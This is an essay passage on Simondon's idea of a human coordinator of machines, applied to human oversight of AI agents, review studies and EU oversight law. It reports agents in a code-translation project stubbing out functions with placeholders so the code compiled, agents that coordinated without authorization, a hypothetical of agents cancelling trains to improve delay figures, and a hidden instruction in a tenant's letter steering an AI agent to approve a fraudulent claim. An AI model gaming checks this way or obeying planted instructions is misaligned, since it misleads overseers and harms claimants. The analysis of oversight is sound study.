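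Johnson's team used the method in a contest that DARPA held in 2013 for simulated humanoid robots. The robots had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose, with a delay of at least half a second between operator and robot. For the hose task, the team compared what the robot and its operator could each contribute:

| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the team provided |
|---|---|---|---|
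| Walking | Could balance by itself | Could add little because of the delay | A reliable walking program |
| Recognizing the hose | Could not | Could do it easily | A virtual hose that she dragged into place on the screen |
| Positioning the hand | Sometimes failed | Sometimes failed | Ways for either to do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grip | Could not | Could, from the right angle | A view that she could turn in any direction |

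The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. The replay often failed because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let her step through the recording, which helped, but if something went wrong she still had to abandon it and record a new one. In the final version she could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the contest's five hose runs, half of the fifty recordings needed her intervention. Eight failed anyway, and the team recovered from all of them.

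The team also kept some awkward controls for moving each joint of the arm separately. The operator used them for only 1 per cent of her arm commands, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without them. Simondon defended the starting crank on similar grounds, since drivers hardly ever needed it but could still use it to start the car when the battery was flat.

Johnson's team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. The winners may simply have had better programmers or a better walking program, since the contest was not a controlled experiment. The history of the recordings is more persuasive because the same people tried the same task in three ways, although they describe their early failures without saying how many there were.

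Simondon's conductor and players also adjust to one another, and he too thought this mattered more than which of them was in charge. But Johnson and colleagues' method is closer to a duet, which has no conductor. Either party can help or direct the other, so a robot might find a route for its operator or warn her about a step. The method doesn't reserve the coordinator's job for a human, and their example has one person and one robot instead of an ensemble.

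### Variation that keeps a system working

Hollnagel and Woods also helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organizations keep working when conditions change. Its central claim is that people prevent far more failures than they cause, mostly by small adjustments that nobody records. Researchers in this field compare "work-as-imagined", the job as managers and designers picture it, with "work-as-done". The hospital's monitoring equipment suited the work as imagined, and the technicians' set-up routine made it fit the work as done.

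Hollnagel and Dekker use the 737 MAX as an example of a design that left too little room for adjustment. Boeing added software to make the new aircraft handle like earlier models, and held that pilots who had flown those models needed no further training. It did not tell pilots about the software until after the first of two fatal crashes, in October 2018. The crew in that crash therefore had no chance to learn what the software could do, or to practise a response, before it forced their aircraft into a dive.

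Following procedures can also be the more dangerous choice in a situation nobody planned for. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a book on the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform. Many of the crew gathered in the living quarters, as the emergency plan required, and died there from the smoke. Many survivors had climbed down or jumped into the sea.

Some errors may result from this adaptability. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argue that some errors come from the same process by which people learn, so no training programme or display will remove every error. They recommend designs that help people recover from errors.

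Dekker and his colleagues apply these ideas by asking workers what obstacles the organization puts in their way and what is the stupidest thing it makes them do to get the job done. A railway that asked its controllers might learn that they ignore a certain alarm in wet weather because its sensor malfunctions. It could then repair the sensor instead of disciplining the controllers.

Hollnagel and Dekker are a little unfair to their predecessors. They quote Fitts on how fallible people are compared with machines, but his list also credited people with several advantages. A harder problem is telling good variation from bad before anyone knows the outcome, since the mate who took manual control of the *Crown Princess* was adapting too. Hollnagel and Dekker say that an organization should keep variation within acceptable limits without forcing people to comply, but they don't explain how to set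 the limits.

Simondon had a similar problem with the margin of indeterminacy, which had to lie between rigid regularity and chance. Like the resilience engineers, he valued a system's openness to circumstances its designers had not foreseen, but he wanted the machine itself to be open, with a person regulating it. In the operating room, the technicians had to supply flexibility that the equipment lacked. He would have credited the staff for this, but he would also have considered it a fault in the equipment.

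### Is Simondon redundant?

The engineers also judge machines by a different standard from Simondon's. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen (2019) say in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness Through Ecological Interfaces* that their field aims to help people work effectively, efficiently and safely, and researchers in all four schools could agree with that. Simondon also judged a machine by technical norms, such as how well its parts support one another and how open it is to information and repair.

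Suppose two boilers heat the care home equally well, safely and cheaply. One is a sealed unit that its maker replaces when it fails. The caretaker can take the other apart, repair it and connect it to solar panels. A resilience engineer might choose the second boiler in case conditions change, but Simondon would think it the better machine even if conditions never changed.

For most practical purposes this difference will not matter. A serious objection to Simondon's account is that engineers have developed much of what it offers, in a form that other people can test. Without reading his 1958 book, an engineer who has to link two railways can study how the controllers and their software work together, design displays that show when a relation between the two systems breaks, and list what each side must observe, predict and direct in the other. Simondon published his account 25 years before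 Hollnagel and Woods published theirs, but that does not make it more useful to her.

The engineers' claims can also be proved wrong. Lau and colleagues expected ecological displays to help throughout but found that they helped with only one kind of task, so designers now know more precisely what to expect of them. It is hard to think of a result that would correct Simondon's comparison with a conductor in the same way.

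The engineers found people making machines compatible and designed tools to help them, but they did not show that every group of open machines permanently needs a human to do this. A defender of Simondon could therefore reply that they identified the coordinator's work but did not reach his idea of a coordinator. The reply is accurate, but it does little to support Simondon's idea, because he did not show that a human is always needed either.

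## Can a person coordinate AI agents that coordinate one another?

Whether a group of open machines always needs a human now matters in practice, because companies run AI agents that assign work to other agents, interpret the results and settle some of the conflicts between them. Simondon gave these jobs to a person because he thought no machine could devise a shared code for two others or question its own ends.

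### How does one agent direct others?

An AI agent of this kind is usually a language model running in a loop. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. One possible action is to start another agent. Suppose a railway asks an agent to rewrite the timetable for a week of engineering works:

1. The lead agent divides the job into tasks, such as rerouting the freight trains, rearranging the crews and writing notices for passengers.
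2. It starts an agent for each task and sends it instructions. The new agent knows only what it receives or can look up, so the instructions have to include everything else that matters.
3. The agents work at the same time and return their results as text or files.
4. The lead agent compares the results. If the freight plan needs a driver whom the crew plan has sent elsewhere, it tells one of the agents to try again.
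5. It combines the results and reports to the person who made the request, or asks her a question if it can't continue.

An ordinary program can also hand out the tasks in a fixed order, with the language models doing only the tasks themselves.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as the person or agent that first asks for its services. A patient who asks a chatbot a medical question is the chatbot's user. If the chatbot passes the question to a specialized medical agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user.

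### A scale based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, which they name after what the user does. The right-hand column of this table applies them to an agent that a care home has told to cut its heating bill:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The manager compares tariffs and asks the agent to add up the costs |
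| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over | The agent compares tariffs while she resets the thermostat |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for advice and preferences | It asks her how warm the bedrooms should be |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission | It asks her to approve a contract with a new supplier |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and switch the agent off | It signs the contract |

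*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, whose levels described a single decision. Feng and colleagues' levels describe a working relationship over a whole task. In their scheme the designer chooses the level, so even a very capable agent could be at level 1.

Other scales define their levels by the agent's role, which can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI system is the "consultant" at level 2, whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user.

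In a group of agents, each relationship has its own level. The manager might only approve what a lead agent does, while the lead agent operates ten others step by step. No single level describes the whole group, but Feng and colleagues discuss which agents would work well together. A group of only level 1 agents would make no progress, because they would all be waiting for an operator. In a group of only level 5 agents, the agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer the group or find its faults. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture to work better, although they haven't tested this. Whoever chooses the mixture makes machines compatible, as Simondon's coordinator does.

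### One engineer and 64 agents

Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he directed a large group of agents. Bun runs software written in JavaScript. Sumner had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In May 2026, he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

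That is roughly 48,700 lines a day. Someone working ten hours a day would have had to read 81 lines a minute to keep up with the original code alone, without looking at the translation. Sumner instead ran about 50 workflows, programs that assigned tasks and collected the results, with up to 64 agents working at once.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

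About two minutes into the full run, the agents started to interfere with one another. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside, restored or discarded unfinished changes. A programmer working alone could use any of these commands safely. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid these commands, and later divided the agents among four copies of the code.

A different problem arose when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, which means converting it into a form a computer can run. They replaced some difficult functions with placeholders that did nothing, so the code could compile but parts of Bun would not have worked. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

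For most of the 11 days, he monitored the workflows, read their output for problems, and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. He also compared much of the old and new code himself, made sure the tests were really running, and decided when to adopt the new version.

These are Sumner's own figures, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Two outside checks support what he says about the size of the project and the use of the new code. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a personal web page, gives almost the same number of lines for the Rust version, just over a million. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found Rust file names from Bun inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither check shows how good the code is or how much human help the agents needed.

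The job was also unusually easy to specify. The old program showed how the new one should behave, and existing tests made more than a million checks on some types of computer. A coordinator connecting two railways would have no such reference to check the work against. Even with these advantages, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner says the team has fixed.

Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code contained a check that also added a file to a list, and it ran in every version of the program. Rust leaves the corresponding check out of the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. Simondon thought that interpreting one system to another required a person. Here the agents did most of the interpreting and got this check wrong, and neither they nor Sumner caught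 the mistake before he adopted the code.

### What do people still do?

Sumner's project was exceptional, so evidence from ordinary work matters too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

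| What they measured | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The doubling in output includes trends that affected the whole company. After allowing for these, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, though they warn that the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Each reviewer's workload also roughly doubled. Throughout, people approved about half of all changes without comment.

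The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, so the shift to automated review doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. That measure doesn't capture undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that machines have taken over part of the checking, but weaker evidence that they do it as well as people.

Open-source projects show a similar change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found many AI-written changes receive no review. When people did take part, they often steered the agent instead of judging its work independently. The role of Simondon's coordinator is closer to steering than to approving finished code, but someone who has steered the agent is partly checking her own work when she reviews the result.

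*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code from 224 organizations with notable AI projects. By June 2026, people wrote 36 per cent as many review comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in general in early 2024. For code with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46 per cent. Reviewers commented less per line on both kinds of code, possibly because the volume was overwhelming them, though some of the code with no detectable AI use may also have been AI-written.

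AI companies publish figures on their own research, but they choose what to measure and they sell the systems being measured. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Of the ones its agents had completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

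An intervention might mean correcting a bad plan or supplying a missing password, so this figure is weak evidence of how much coordinating people did. It also leaves out failed tasks. The breakdown of the agents' activity is better evidence. High-level planning was only a small part of it, and most of their work was coding, testing, monitoring and repairs, which suggests that people were still deciding much of what to investigate.

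Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition, under which Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand what she approves.

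They also quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on a stage of automation that Anthropic is working towards. In it, hundreds to thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". The figure is not a count of the agents Anthropic runs now.

### Has the coordinator moved up a level?

Sumner's work resembles that of Simondon's coordinator in many ways. He noticed that agents following reasonable instructions were incompatible with one another, and he changed the rules that connected them. He also knew the code, having written the first version of Bun himself. One could say that the person still coordinates the machines, which are now more numerous and more capable.

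The phrase "a higher level" is so broad that it can mean almost anything. If setting a goal makes someone a coordinator, anyone who types a request is one, however little she knows about what happens next. Simondon's conductor must also be able to interpret the piece.

Some researchers at AI companies may no longer meet this standard. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code and that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Such a researcher ranks above the factory worker Simondon described but is just as estranged from the machine.

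Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people who directed it, who could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The auditors would need to check only a random sample of the work. If people failed to understand a quarter of it, the chance of 17 audits all passing would be 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 per cent.

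No AI company has tried these audits yet. They would test the claim that people remain coordinators. Sumner might well pass, since he knew the old code and helped design the process, but a supervisor who had read only summaries would probably fail.

### Was the claim true only of its time?

Simondon may have been right about the machines of 1958 but wrong about later ones. Alioui (2025), in *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon*, finds it paradoxical that a philosopher of technology and information took no specific interest in computing. Simondon mentioned calculating machines but did not develop an account of programs that interpret other programs' output and write new instructions for those programs.

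The agents in Sumner's project helped write the guide that connected the two languages, and they found and corrected many faults without waiting for him. This counts against Simondon's view that only a living being can find a code for machines that don't share one.

Sumner's interventions show that a person was there and solved the problem, but not that the agents still needed a person. To find out whether they did, someone would have to give another agent the same power to stop the workflows and change their rules, then see whether it noticed the conflict as quickly. Similarly, OpenAI's figures show how often people intervened, but not how often only a person could have done so. An argument that relies on what agents cannot do also has to be rechecked whenever a better model appears.

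The evidence makes Simondon's view that the coordinator must be human look weak as a technical claim, but it doesn't show that machines have taken over the whole role. Agents have also coordinated in ways nobody authorized, so their ability to coordinate doesn't guarantee that they will do it for a purpose anyone else accepts.

### Who decides what the coordination is for?

Sumner decided that Bun should be rewritten, that the new version should behave like the old one, and that the result was good enough to adopt. The agents did most of the work in between. Machines might therefore take over the coordinating while people still decide its purpose. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that a person must coordinate, and it draws on Simondon's stronger argument, that a machine cannot question its own ends.

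That inability may not last either. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. If it chose good ones, it would be hard to argue that machines cannot choose what to pursue. One could still argue that machines should not have the final say, because people have to live with the results and need someone they can hold responsible. This is a moral or political claim, so evidence that an agent can choose well would not refute it.

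The change also moves the claim somewhat away from Simondon's account of technology. Alioui explains that Simondon did not define a technical object by its purpose, and that he distinguished how it works from the result it produces. The main skill of Simondon's coordinator was making machines compatible. A person who leaves that to agents and decides only what they should achieve is closer to Sheridan's supervisor, whose last task might be to judge what is good.

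Deciding on a purpose still takes some technical knowledge. The agents that filled Bun with placeholders were doing what Sumner had asked, and he had to understand the code to see that this wasn't what he wanted. If a railway manager told agents to reduce delays, they might cancel the trains most likely to be late. If she looked only at the delay figures, she would think they had succeeded. She has to know enough about the timetable to recognize that the agents have misunderstood her, though she doesn't have to be on duty every minute.

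It also matters who decides the agents' purpose. Sumner decided to adopt the new version of Bun, which Willison says appears to run on millions of devices. Few owners of those devices would expect a say in which programming language Bun uses. A tenant whose housing benefit depends on a group of agents has a much better claim to a say in what the agents are meant to achieve, and an engineer's approval of the system does not give her that say.

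## What does Simondon add, and what does he leave out?

A tenant has a real say in what a group of agents does only if someone can change the agents when she wins her argument. European oversight rules mainly let a person refuse a system's output or stop the system. Simondon's account suggests four further steps: judging a machine partly by how open it is, overseeing whole ensembles, letting the overseer modify and reconnect machines, and making technical knowledge a condition of control. Engineers and lawyers have come close to all four without drawing on him, so his versions need to add something a designer or legislator could use.

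### Building correction into the machine

In his chapter on engines, Simondon makes a comparison that fits human oversight well, though he didn't apply it there. In a water-cooled engine, a belt drives the pump that circulates the water. If the belt breaks, the engine has only a few minutes of cooling left, even though every other part is sound. An air-cooled engine loses heat by running, so it has no separate cooling system to fail. Simondon considers the air-cooled engine more concrete, and says that machines made of isolated systems are more fragile.

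The clerk who oversees the housing software is like the pump, because the software can work exactly as its provider intended and still refuse tenants it should accept when she is tired or away. By Simondon's principle, the provider should build correction into the software's normal operation instead of relying on a person to add it.

The idea that openness belongs in the design is already partly present in Article 14, which requires the provider to design the system for oversight, and more fully present in ecological displays and coactive design. Simondon adds the claim that openness makes a machine better in itself, whether or not anyone ever needs to correct it.

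That is hard to turn into a rule because he gives no scale for openness, and his standards conflict. In the same chapter, he says that the early, made-to-measure object leaves the way open for new possibilities, while the mature industrial object is coherent in itself and people's needs "mold themselves" onto it. He calls the features that a manufacturer adds to suit individual buyers a dead weight. He might see a housing program with special provisions for lodgers, hospital patients and separated parents as overloaded in the same way. But he could also call it open because it responds to more information, so his standard is too vague to enforce.

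A legislator who wanted the useful part would have to require specific abilities instead. For example, the law might require the software to accept late information, such as a hospital letter, and reconsider the claim. It might also require that the city be able to replace the rule about lodgers without buying a new system. In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon postulates that the parts of a whole are "relatively detachable" from it, and a designer could use that as a criterion.

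Each opening also creates risks. If an AI agent reads tenants' letters, a fraudster can hide an instruction in one of them telling the agent to approve his claim. The rule would therefore have to specify which information may change which decisions.

### Two correct systems and a wrong decision

The fraud mark that passes from the tax department to the housing office shows how much harm two systems can do together, even when each works as intended. Suppose the tax software marks 100 residents and investigators find fraud in 10 of them. That may be a good result if the mark only decides whose papers the investigators read. But if the housing software refuses all 100, 90 honest people lose their benefit.

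Simondon's idea of overseeing the ensemble is familiar in engineering, where Hollnagel and Dekker already warn that changing one part of a system changes how the others work. It would add something to the legal rules on oversight. The SCHUFA judgment comes closest to it in law, but puts nobody in charge of the connection before someone complains.

No one could enforce Simondon's idea of a human coordinator without first defining where the ensemble ends. Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2026) report in *AI after Simondon* on a panel they held in Milan in 2025. Iapaolo argued in a paper there that self-driving cars spread perception, decisions and responsibility across sensors, infrastructure, regulations and road users. On that view, the ensemble could be a whole city, which is too much for any one person to oversee.

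A workable rule could apply only when one system's output counts against a person in another system. The two organizations would have to:

- record what the sender means by the output and what the receiver does with it
- give a named person authority over the connection
- tell her before either of them changes its software.

Even this could be a lot of work, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of systems. A set of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 systems, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. Most pairs will exchange nothing, but a large city would probably still need a team whose members each know part of the network. Simondon's image of a single conductor doesn't show how to divide that work.

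### The power to reconnect

Under Article 14, a clerk could reverse refusals one claim at a time. Simondon's coordinator would change what the fraud mark does, for instance so that a marked claim goes to a person for review instead of being refused automatically. That would prevent all 90 wrongful refusals, provided the reviewer judged those claims correctly.

Simondon's description of reconnecting machines as useful work is also a restatement. The hospital technicians who rebuilt their monitoring screen before each operation were doing this, and Baum and Laux allow for a person on the loop who changes the software. Making the authority to reconnect machines part of the overseer's job would be new in European rules, which let a city give its clerk this authority but don't require it.

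The power would also mean that her mistakes could affect more claims. If she wrongly overrides one refusal, the city pays one claim it should have refused, but if she sets up the connection badly, it may get thousands wrong. A rule that gave her this power would therefore need to provide a test copy of both systems, a colleague to check her work, and a quick way to restore the old connection. It would also have to settle whether the city or the software companies are responsible for any resulting errors.

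She will rarely be able to rewrite a neural network, so she would instead change what information goes into it, what happens to its output and when a person has to decide. This is a modest kind of invention, but it would be enough to help the 90 tenants.

### Knowing how the machine works

Simondon wanted people to start learning about machines well before they had to oversee one. Sunseri's *Technological Humanism in Gilbert Simondon* (2024) describes the laboratory Simondon set up in the basement of his school in Tours, where pupils experimented with the machines he discussed in class. He wanted them to understand how a machine worked before they thought of it as a means to a task. In articles from 1953 and 1954, he proposed workshops of this kind as part of a school reform. He objected to a system in which pupils at academic schools could become engineers while those at technical schools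 became workers.

AI literacy usually has a different aim. In her abstract for the Milan panel, published in *Simondon and AI* (Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, 2025), Aires says that the emphasis has been on using AI safely and competently, and that few people have looked at learning about AI itself. She proposes teaching how the systems function, partly through analogies that make opaque techniques easier to grasp.

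In the housing office, a clerk with AI literacy would know that the software can be biased and that she should check its refusals. If she also had the knowledge Simondon had in mind, she could predict that adding a lodger would raise the household's recorded income and push the claim over a limit.

For people in charge of a system, though, Bodkin and colleagues have already proposed something more precise, comprehension audits. Simondon suggests no exam or pass mark, so a rule based on his idea would have to borrow them. The rule might, for example, let the clerk change the connection only if she can usually predict what the software will do when one fact in a test claim changes. Her employer would also have to give her time to learn.

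Simondon's version differs mainly in that he wants everyone to share this knowledge. According to Sunseri, he admired the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work, because it published the procedures of many trades, although craftsmen wanted to keep them secret. The equivalent today would be for the city to publish how its software reaches a refusal. A tenants' adviser could then find out how the fraud mark affected decisions without waiting for an official to notice. The company that sells the software might object, as the craftsmen did.

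Two recent readers of Simondon give reasons to doubt that people can share technical knowledge as widely as he hoped. In his abstract for the Milan panel, Reigeluth says that AI systems are now too large and complex for an individual user to understand adequately, and that engineers admit they don't always understand what they have built. He proposes a technical culture that belongs to groups and includes maintaining and caring for systems as well as mastering them. Alioui objects that the ideal in Simondon's 1958 theses conflicts with the apparent practical need for a division of labour.

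A city could partly meet both objections if its clerks, engineers and tenants' advisers each understood a part of the system and had to explain that part to the others. That would be more than AI literacy, but it is still unclear whether it would give them better control of the software.

### Thirty-four buttons

Santuber and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply Simondon to oversight law, reading Article 14 of the AI Act through his idea of alienation. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and treats people merely as its users, which in their view turns the machine back into a servant. They also describe a second estrangement, between law and technology. Legal language is ambiguous, so people can dispute what a rule means and how an official applied it. An AI system's output seems to be either accurate or inaccurate, which leaves less to argue about. Santuber and colleagues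 therefore want human oversight to be a way of contesting what a system does, instead of supervising it.

Their proposal doesn't fit easily with Simondon's coordinator. They say that machines now organize information themselves, and that people who still think of themselves as its organizers have a false identity. Simondon called the human being the permanent organizer of a society of technical objects. The two views are compatible up to a point, because his coordinator organizes the relations between machines and can leave information processing to them.

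Santuber and colleagues also say that neither humans nor AI systems are superior and that each transforms the other. This resembles Simondon's wish to put the person among the machines, but he gives the person a task he thinks no machine can perform. Santuber and colleagues don't discuss his passage about the coordinator, so they leave it unclear who would make machines compatible if people stopped organizing them.

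They turned their argument into an installation, *The Ops Room*, shown at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in 2025. Visitors walked among 33 screen modules showing video of police and military operations, while software searched the images for weapons, armed officers and protests. Instead of Article 14's single stop button, visitors had 34 glowing red buttons and no way to stop the system. Pressing a button might make the software look for a threat, detect motion or draw boxes around objects. The artists assigned these commands to the buttons at random and supplied no manual. According to the *Installation Setup* page on Human Oversaight's website, the purpose was to give the overseer "just enough space to feel unsure" about the risk or the target.

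The installation fairly illustrates that stop buttons can give an overseer a false sense of control. But as a model for oversight, it is close to the opposite of what Simondon wanted. He had his pupils handle machines so that they would understand them, and it is hard to understand a machine whose controls follow no pattern. Santuber and colleagues describe what visitors could do but report no test of whether visitors understood the software better afterwards or noticed more of its errors.

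The proposal would change little in practice until someone decided who may contest a decision, what information they get, who hears the challenge, and whether the decision stands in the meantime. The GDPR already lets people contest some automated decisions, and Laux's safeguards include enforceable accountability. Santuber and colleagues go further and want people to contest systems together. Delacroix's *Ensemble Contestability* has a similar aim and proposes incentives for collective as well as individual contestation over time.

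A joint challenge could help with the fraud mark. If 90 tenants each appealed separately, the city might reopen 90 files without changing the connection between the two systems. If they could challenge the mark together, the city would have to examine that connection. Contestation can therefore show a coordinator that something is wrong, but she would still have to decide what to change and make sure that both departments' systems kept working.

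### How well do his concepts fit AI?

Several of the eleven presentations on the Milan panel questioned how far Simondon's concepts apply to AI. In their report, Iapaolo and colleagues warn that Simondon developed his ideas in response to particular machines and mid-century disputes. They recommend testing the ideas on AI and revising them where necessary.

The term that needs most care is individuation, the process by which something becomes an individual. An AI system may not individuate just because it talks to people or acquires tools. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) finds Simondon useful for thinking about conversations with language models, but says it would be unwarranted to call every such exchange individuation in his strict sense. In his abstract for the panel, Rella asks what kind of individual an algorithm could be, and what threshold it crosses when it becomes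 an agent. These may be good questions, but an overseer can repair the connection between two programs without answering them.

Another paper from the panel, by Raffaele Buono, draws on 18 months of fieldwork in a laboratory that works on robotics, AI and neuroscience. Buono describes a simplified experiment in which a small network that had sorted red and blue pixels neatly was then given a purple one. He argues that a person can use a difference like this to discover a new meaning, while the network absorbs it by adjusting its parameters. This resembles Simondon's distinction between a living being's learning and a machine's training. But an experiment with one simple network can't show that every AI system is incapable of learning in Simondon's sense. Buono also asks how well Simondon's vocabulary describes machine learning.

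Alioui points to a more basic gap in Simondon's work, the lack of a philosophy of language. AI agents now coordinate one another largely in words, and their misunderstandings may be about what a sentence means. Anyone applying Simondon to these agents would have to look elsewhere for an account of meaning.

### Friday afternoon in the housing office

Suppose the city has adopted all four ideas and put a coordinator in charge of the connection between its tax and housing software. It is four o'clock, and she has been at her screen since eight. The housing office will send 200 refusals at five, so she has 18 seconds to check each one. She suspects that an update has changed the meaning of the fraud mark, but she last repaired the connection two years ago and has forgotten how. If she disconnects the two systems, hundreds of payments will be late. Her manager has promised the council no backlog,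 and she doesn't know whether the city will support her if she is wrong.

Simondon would help her recognize that the problem lies between the systems, but he does not tell her employer how long she can stay attentive, how often she needs to practise or how much time each claim requires. He noticed that repetition dulls a worker's awareness of her machine but did not recommend breaks, shorter shifts or simulators. He also does not explain who should be liable for a decision she made in 18 seconds.

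Simondon's most serious omission may be employers, because her manager could solve most of these problems. *Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* (2022) argues that he put too much weight on people's psychological and physical relation to machines, and so underestimated how far politics and economics cause alienation and shape the machines themselves. His chapter on engines supports this criticism. In it he ranks technical causes of progress above economic ones, and gives aviation and military equipment as fields where technical demands prevail over cost. A city buying housing software, by contrast, may have to choose the cheapest.

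Critics have made a similar complaint about his politics. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, he took for granted the position of power that his educational programme depends on, and trusted political institutions to be neutral in social conflicts. A better education would not protect the coordinator from a manager who wanted her to leave the connection alone. In another of the Milan abstracts, Stellinga adds that Simondon overlooked technical objects as "public things", which people relate to together as citizens. The tenants have this kind of stake in the housing software, even if they never use it.

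Bardin and Rodriguez, in *A vindication of Simondon's political anthropology*, defend him as a political thinker using his concept of the transindividual, a relation between people that goes beyond their social roles and changes them. Combes explains in *Simondon. Individu et collectivité* that another person makes me question myself once I stop meeting her only through her function. If the clerk came to know a tenant as more than a claim number, for example, she might start to doubt the rule she was applying. Conflicts over a system may well begin like this, but the tenant would still need a right of appeal and the clerk some protection from her employer.

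Combes also criticizes Simondon for neglecting techniques that people practise on themselves without tools, such as those of ascetics and shamans. Good oversight depends on more ordinary techniques of this kind, like a clerk's habit of rechecking whatever looks obviously right. A theory that starts with technical objects can easily miss such habits, although they may matter as much as the display on the clerk's screen.

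The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who drew on Simondon's work, objected that Simondon imagined an original, "magical" stage of humanity before technology, and therefore treated alienation as a temporary condition that good technicians could overcome. Stiegler thought humans had been technical from the start. Barthélemy replies that Stiegler misreads the 1958 book as a history of culture, when it analyses how different ways of thinking develop from one another.

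Stiegler's objection matters for oversight whether or not he is right about the book. If technology always shapes the people who use it, no overseer's judgment of the machine is purely human. Baum and Laux's clinician, whose idea of a patient in danger comes partly from the warning system she oversees, would then be a typical case. Learning how the system works would not by itself make her independent of it.

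### Was he writing for operators at all?

One defence of Simondon is that he offered a theory of technical objects, not a manual for operators. This is reasonable for his analysis of engines, margins of indeterminacy and ensembles, since he can describe how machines work without describing the people who operate them.

It is less convincing for the coordinator. She is a person with a job, and Simondon claims that open machines need her permanently, so he should be able to show that people can do the job, or at least what would count as doing it badly. He gives no test for either. For the fraud mark, the city could count how many honest tenants lose their benefit before the coordinator finds the fault, and how many new faults her repair introduces, but it would have to take both measures from human-factors research.
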